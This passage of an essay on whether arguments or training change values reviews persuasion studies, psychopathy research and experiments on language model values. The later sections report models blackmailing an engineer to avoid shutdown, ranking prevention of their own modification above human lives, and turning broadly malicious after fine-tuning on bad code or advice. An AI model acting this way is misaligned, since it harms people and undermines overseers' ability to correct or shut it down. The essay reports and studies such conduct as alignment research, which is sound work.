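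Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

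The fading suggests that no terminal goal had changed, since a parent does not stop caring about a child after ten months. It doesn't quite prove this, because people can lose terminal goals as well as gain them, and they also forget facts. Still, people who had newly come to care about children should have given again when the second pound arrived. The conversation seems to have given people a vivid reason to act on a concern they already had, and most had forgotten that reason by the autumn.

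### Psychopathy and knowing without caring

In all these experiments, the persuaders could count on listeners who cared about something relevant. People with psychopathy may be the closest human example of listeners who do not. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, and reduced guilt and empathy. Psychopathic offenders are up to four times as likely as other offenders to reoffend within a year of leaving prison. If people with psychopathy fully understand that an act is wrong and are not moved by it, they resemble the mind beside the train tracks in Yudkowsky's "fuzzle" example.

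Psychologists have tried to test whether psychopaths understand morality, often with a task first designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three think it acceptable to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but not to hit someone, whatever the teacher says. They thus distinguish moral rules from conventions that depend on authority. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave the task to psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals and found that they did not reliably make this distinction. He attributed this to their lack of empathy, since someone unmoved by a victim's distress may see no difference between hurting a person and breaking a dress code.

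Blair's offenders, however, tended to say that nothing was acceptable, even talking in class with the teacher's permission. This error was surprising because one would expect a callous person to treat hitting as just another rule that a teacher could suspend. Blair's sample was small, and he suspected that the offenders wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, which an inmate hoping for release has good reason to do.

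In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task so that calling every act wrong no longer helped. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones. A prisoner's total psychopathy score had no relation to how well he did. Some components of psychopathy did predict performance, as did intelligence, so the result does not show that every psychopath's moral knowledge is intact. But it removes most of the support for the view that psychopaths in general cannot tell moral wrongs from broken conventions.

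Experiments with moral dilemmas are harder to reconcile. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* asked people both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits affected only the second answer, as we would expect if people with these traits knew what was right but did not care. The paper also lists several earlier studies in which psychopathy made people more willing to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and several in which it made no difference.

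*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests that some of the null results arose because ordinary dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person could apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked members of the public separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, they found that psychopathic traits did affect moral judgement. If this explanation is right, some psychopathic people may misjudge what they cannot feel, and so have only a partial understanding.

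A moral internalist can also object that psychopaths do not really grasp that an act is wrong, and know only that other people call it wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review, reports a study that tried to separate the two by asking online workers to judge dilemmas either by their own standards or by what they thought society would accept. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of social norms, those traits should have been related to both kinds of answer in the same way. *Beyond Trolleyology* concludes that knowledge of social norms and personal standards both play a part.

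Psychopathy is therefore a suggestive but imperfect example of understanding without caring. It comes in degrees, and the experimenters disagree about how much psychopaths understand. None of them tried to argue their subjects into caring, so their results do not show whether a psychopath could be persuaded to care. Many psychopaths want money, comfort and freedom from prison, as other people do, and one can reason with them about these.

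### An audience of one species

Even a psychopath has a human brain and had a human childhood. Participants in the persuasion experiments also shared a dislike of pain, a wish to seem consistent, a capacity for disgust and some tenderness towards children. Natural selection and culture had already produced these traits, so the persuaders did not have to create them. Rokeach relied on students' discomfort at looking selfish, Rachels on their dislike of cruelty, and the fundraisers on sympathy for children.

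The participants were also a narrow sample, mostly American students and people in Britain and the United States who were paid to take part online. An argument that persuaded all of them might fail in a society where people rank values differently. Even testing it in every human society would not show whether it works on minds with no human ancestry.

Failures to persuade humans are equally hard to generalize to other minds. If most of the effect of the most persuasive AI models faded within ten months, the reason may be how human memory works, and a mind that forgot nothing might stay persuaded. A paperclip machine that read the fundraisers' conversations would learn how many meals a pound buys, and might use that to predict what donors will do. Language models fall between humans and the paperclip machine, because they have no human ancestors but learned from an enormous amount of human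 writing. Researchers can also try to change their values directly.

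## Experiments on the values of language models

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or part of a word, comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. At this stage the model can continue almost any text in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it on examples of how an assistant should answer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and further adjustments to the weights make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

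### Training compared with selection

Reinforcement learning is somewhat like natural selection, because answers vary and the successful kinds become more common. It can also leave a model with something like a proxy goal. For example, if scorers tend to prefer confident answers, the model may become confident even when it is wrong. Learning from human text is more like acculturation, since the model picks up what people praise and condemn from their writing.

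Developers decide what to reward in training, as a dog breeder does, whereas nobody decides what natural selection favors. Training also calculates roughly how to change each weight to improve the result, rather than relying on blind variation. A model that scores well doesn't produce offspring, and its own weights are adjusted slightly instead. Companies do abandon some models and build on others, which is closer to selection, but they have done this for only a few generations.

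The comparison with acculturation has limits too. A child learns values from particular people and has to live among them, whereas a model learns to imitate everyone whose writing is in its training text, including people who despised one another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave it a fictional situation in which it could sabotage cancer research, and it behaved much better when the story called the AI Claude than when the story gave the AI another name. They think that when its training as an assistant doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from human writing about how AIs behave, much of it science fiction.

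### Choosing between two states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have values or merely repeat scattered opinions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders. "Prefer" here describes a pattern in a model's answers, whether or not the model wants anything as a person does.

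They summarized each model's answers by giving every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistency. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] ),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76 per cent of the time.

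Utilities can fit a model's choices well only if those choices are consistent with one another. They cannot describe circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model's favourite in each pair were random, one in four sets of three outcomes would form such a circle on average. In the largest models, fewer than one in a hundred did. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better.

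The larger models also seemed to value some outcomes as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings, in which each start made one ending more likely. In larger models, the utility of a start depended more closely on the endings it was likely to lead to. This pattern broke down when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when working hard made a promotion less likely. So the models' answers contain at least a counterpart to the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals. It is less clear how far these utilities guide behaviour. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

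Models from different companies became more alike in their values as they became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the similarity would reflect shared training more than independent discovery of the same moral truth. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force. They also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi and the pill, though Mazeika and colleagues found no sign that the models actively resisted such changes.

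The most widely repeated finding was that GPT-4o, a model from the company OpenAI, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These figures come from fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a, one life in the favoured country has the same utility as e^((difference in b) / a) lives in the other. If a is 0.3 and the values of b differ by 0.69, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. But if both spreads are 1, a difference of 0.69 means the model would pick the favoured life over the other only about 69 per cent of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a fairly mild bias, and small changes in the utilities will change the rate a lot.

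### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, wording and labels, and put long software logs before them. The rankings hardly changed. Some models kept answering "A", or kept answering "B", regardless of which outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference, and the utilities fitted better when they averaged the answers from the two orders. That is reasonable, but allowing only two answers forces an indifferent model to pick one. The prompts in *Mind the Gap* (2026) also offer "equal preference" and "depends" as answers.

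In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task rather than the wording. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes taken from Mazeika and colleagues' categories. They made the same kind of choice either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The overall rankings stayed very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. In every task, the models generally ranked saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was about two and a half times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI itself above preventing one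 death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

In a related experiment on how models rank countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of changing the task with the effect of rewording. On one model, rewording made a significant difference in 10 per cent of the tests, and changing the task made one in 37 per cent. At their threshold, about 5 per cent of tests would show a significant difference by chance. So Mazeika and colleagues were right that these preferences survive most rewording, but that doesn't show that they survive a change of task.

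Other studies found less stability even when the task stayed the same. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the scenario moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others. According to *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), phrasing a question as a command seems to make a model more likely to pick the first option.

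People's answers depend on framing too, so none of this shows that models lack values. A model writing a Reddit post may also be estimating what a Reddit user would choose, just as a speechwriter can write for a politician without sharing the politician's views. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this kind of estimate from a change in the model's own preferences. The two may not differ in a system that learned to imitate many writers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) takes a middle position, describing a model's choices with several rankings instead of one. That would fit Heylighen's view that an organism's many selectors never combine into a single utility function.

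### From bad code to bad character

Developers can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

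*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect and showed that it extends beyond code. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance also made it broadly malicious, while training it on good advice about the same subjects did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

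Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers. The model received only a score, with no examples of bad conduct to copy, and still became malicious on other subjects. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy". This suggests the training selected a character the model could already imitate.

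To test this, Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for patterns of activity that had become stronger after the bad training. One of these was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions improved their answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports similar results for a set of patterns extracted from a model before any bad training. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

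This evidence counts against the more optimistic version of Heylighen's claim that models absorb human values from text, since a few thousand examples can determine whether a model responds like a decent character or a villain. But it supports his view that the values come from human text, because the model began to act like a familiar kind of villain from human stories rather than pursue something like paperclips or pebbles.

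The change can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, some of them unrelated to ethics. This is consistent with Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, because the model had no way to prevent the training.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the problem while keeping over 90 per cent of their performance on that task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training examples, and suggests that it may partly reflect how researchers built their data and tests. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026)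 found that the effect varied widely between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would go wrong. Many experimenters have seen some broad change, but "the model became evil" is too simple a description of it.

### Whether ability stays the same

Emergent misalignment seems to show that intelligence and goals can vary separately, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Fine-tuning changed how a model treats people without obviously making it less intelligent. Checking this requires measuring both intelligence and goals, because a model that has only become confused will also give bad answers.

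Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 sets of examples. They measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They also tested the models on science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions. Their measure of the rise in misconduct is

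(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model misbehaved 20 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 44 per cent afterwards, the rise is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. Zero means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

| Model | Rise in misconduct | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
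| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability, and four of those six still misbehaved considerably more. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions had almost no such effect, so the bad answers caused the change. Ministral is a weaker example because it also lost ability, which may explain part of its high misconduct score. Most of the other models also gave fewer coherent answers, which weakens their results too. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers from the misconduct scores, but a model that rambles a quarter more often has been impaired in a way the ability tests didn't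 detect. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual design.

Within these limits, the experiment supports the view that a model's abilities are separate from its values. Two versions of a model can do about equally well on arithmetic while one is much more deceptive than the other, so whatever makes a model good at arithmetic does not also make it honest.

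It gives much less support to the claim that any goal could accompany any level of intelligence. The tests used school-level problems and models well below the best of 2026, so they cannot show what a far more intelligent mind would value. Both versions of each model also learned from human text, and both behave in recognizably human ways. Nor does a malicious answer to a single question show that a model has a terminal goal. A model that recommends robbing a bank has not shown that it would work toward a robbery over a long period, and it may behave quite differently in another setting.

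The experiments also show that a model's values are linked, since training a model to give bad advice about cars changed its opinion of humanity. These links make some combinations of goals much easier to train than others. For example, a designer might have trouble training a model to be dishonest about cars and honest about everything else. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about the relation between goals and intelligence.

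### Training a model on reasons

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants its models to have and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic expected that explaining its intentions thoroughly would be more likely to produce good values than giving a list of rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways so that they can apply broad principles to new situations.

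Anthropic uses this document in training to produce examples and rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The model therefore does not simply read it at the start of each conversation. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), the document is more than ten times as long as the published instructions that Claude Opus 4.5 reads before each conversation. Before Anthropic published the document, a user found that Opus 4.5 could recite much of an earlier version from its training.

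Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the reasons make a difference, using fictional situations in which a model could do something clearly wrong to achieve its goal. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him, reasoning that they could not serve American interests once shut down. Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental reasoning about survival.

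Claude Sonnet 4 did something wrong in 22 per cent of trials, averaged over three such situations. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then produced a second set of examples in which the assistant also resisted but was more likely to discuss its values and why the act would be wrong. Fine-tuning on these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when every set had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

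Another set of examples worked about as well with far less text. In these, the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. The quality of the advice was very important. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent when they included it.

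Examples of good behaviour changed models' conduct more when they came with explanations, and the effect carried over to situations quite unlike the examples. One plausible reason is that an explanation links the act to ideas the model already has. An example of refusing to blackmail an engineer could teach a model many things, including that it should not harm engineers. Explaining that blackmail is a form of coercion makes it clearer which other acts are wrong for the same reason.

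But the two sets differed in more than their reasons. Kutasov and colleagues had instructed the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans when producing the second set, so those answers also showed a more scrupulous character. Stories about admirable AIs improved conduct too, although they weren't about blackmail and many described only ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, these stories and documents about the constitution together reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Perhaps the reasons work mainly by showing what sort of character is speaking, as the insecure code seems to do.

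Learning about this character also did not make models fully adopt it. After training on the documents, they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The good effects persisted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a small Claude model. All these results come from a company testing its own methods on its own models, and other developers may get different results.

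In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), adding short explanations to the training examples slightly lowered a model's score on a multilingual test of values, from 0.776 to 0.759. A small model had written the explanations, and the test measured agreement with expected answers rather than resistance to temptation. The result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's, but it shows that adding explanations does not always help.

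### Arguing with a model and training it

An argument that persuades a person can also leave a lasting change in their brain. An argument in a conversation with a language model can affect the answers that follow, but it usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. If someone argues a model out of a moral opinion, another user who later asks the same question will normally get the original opinion. Some products save notes from earlier conversations, but the model reads these as additional text, and its weights stay the same.

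Training changes a model's weights, so it affects every later conversation, and it doesn't require the model to find anything convincing. Training on examples makes the words in them more likely, whether they contain a proof, a fallacy or a story. Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o no argument for despising humanity, and Wang and colleagues gave their reasoning model only scores.

Training a language model to have different values is like rebuilding Carroll's Tortoise so that it draws the inference, rather than giving it another premise. Yudkowsky's claim that no argument compels every possible mind could be true even if some training procedure could give almost any values to almost any language model. Such a procedure would not show that the values were justified, since developers could use it to give opposite values to two copies of the same model.

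The constitution is a mixed case, because it is an argument that Anthropic uses as training material. If its reasons work because they are good, good reasons should change a model more than bad ones. One could test this by training one copy of a model on sound reasons for refusing to blackmail people and another on equally fluent but fallacious reasons, with the same conduct in both sets of training data. If both copies improved equally, the improvement would not depend on the quality of the argument.

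None of the experiments on training tests whether a counter-argument in conversation can change a model's moral judgement. There is some evidence that a model's reasoning within a conversation doesn't always determine what it does. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but did not act on them in its reply. It acted more consistently on concern for others, perhaps because its training had rewarded replies that expressed such concern.

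A model that changes its judgement after an objection may also just be agreeing with the user. To rule this out, an experimenter could give some copies of the model a strong objection, others a weak one, and others only a statement that the user disagrees. The experimenter would also have to argue against both correct and mistaken judgements, since a model that gives up both equally readily is not responding to the merits of the argument. Even a model that responded only to strong objections might be applying values it already had, as the students did when they read Rachels on eating meat.
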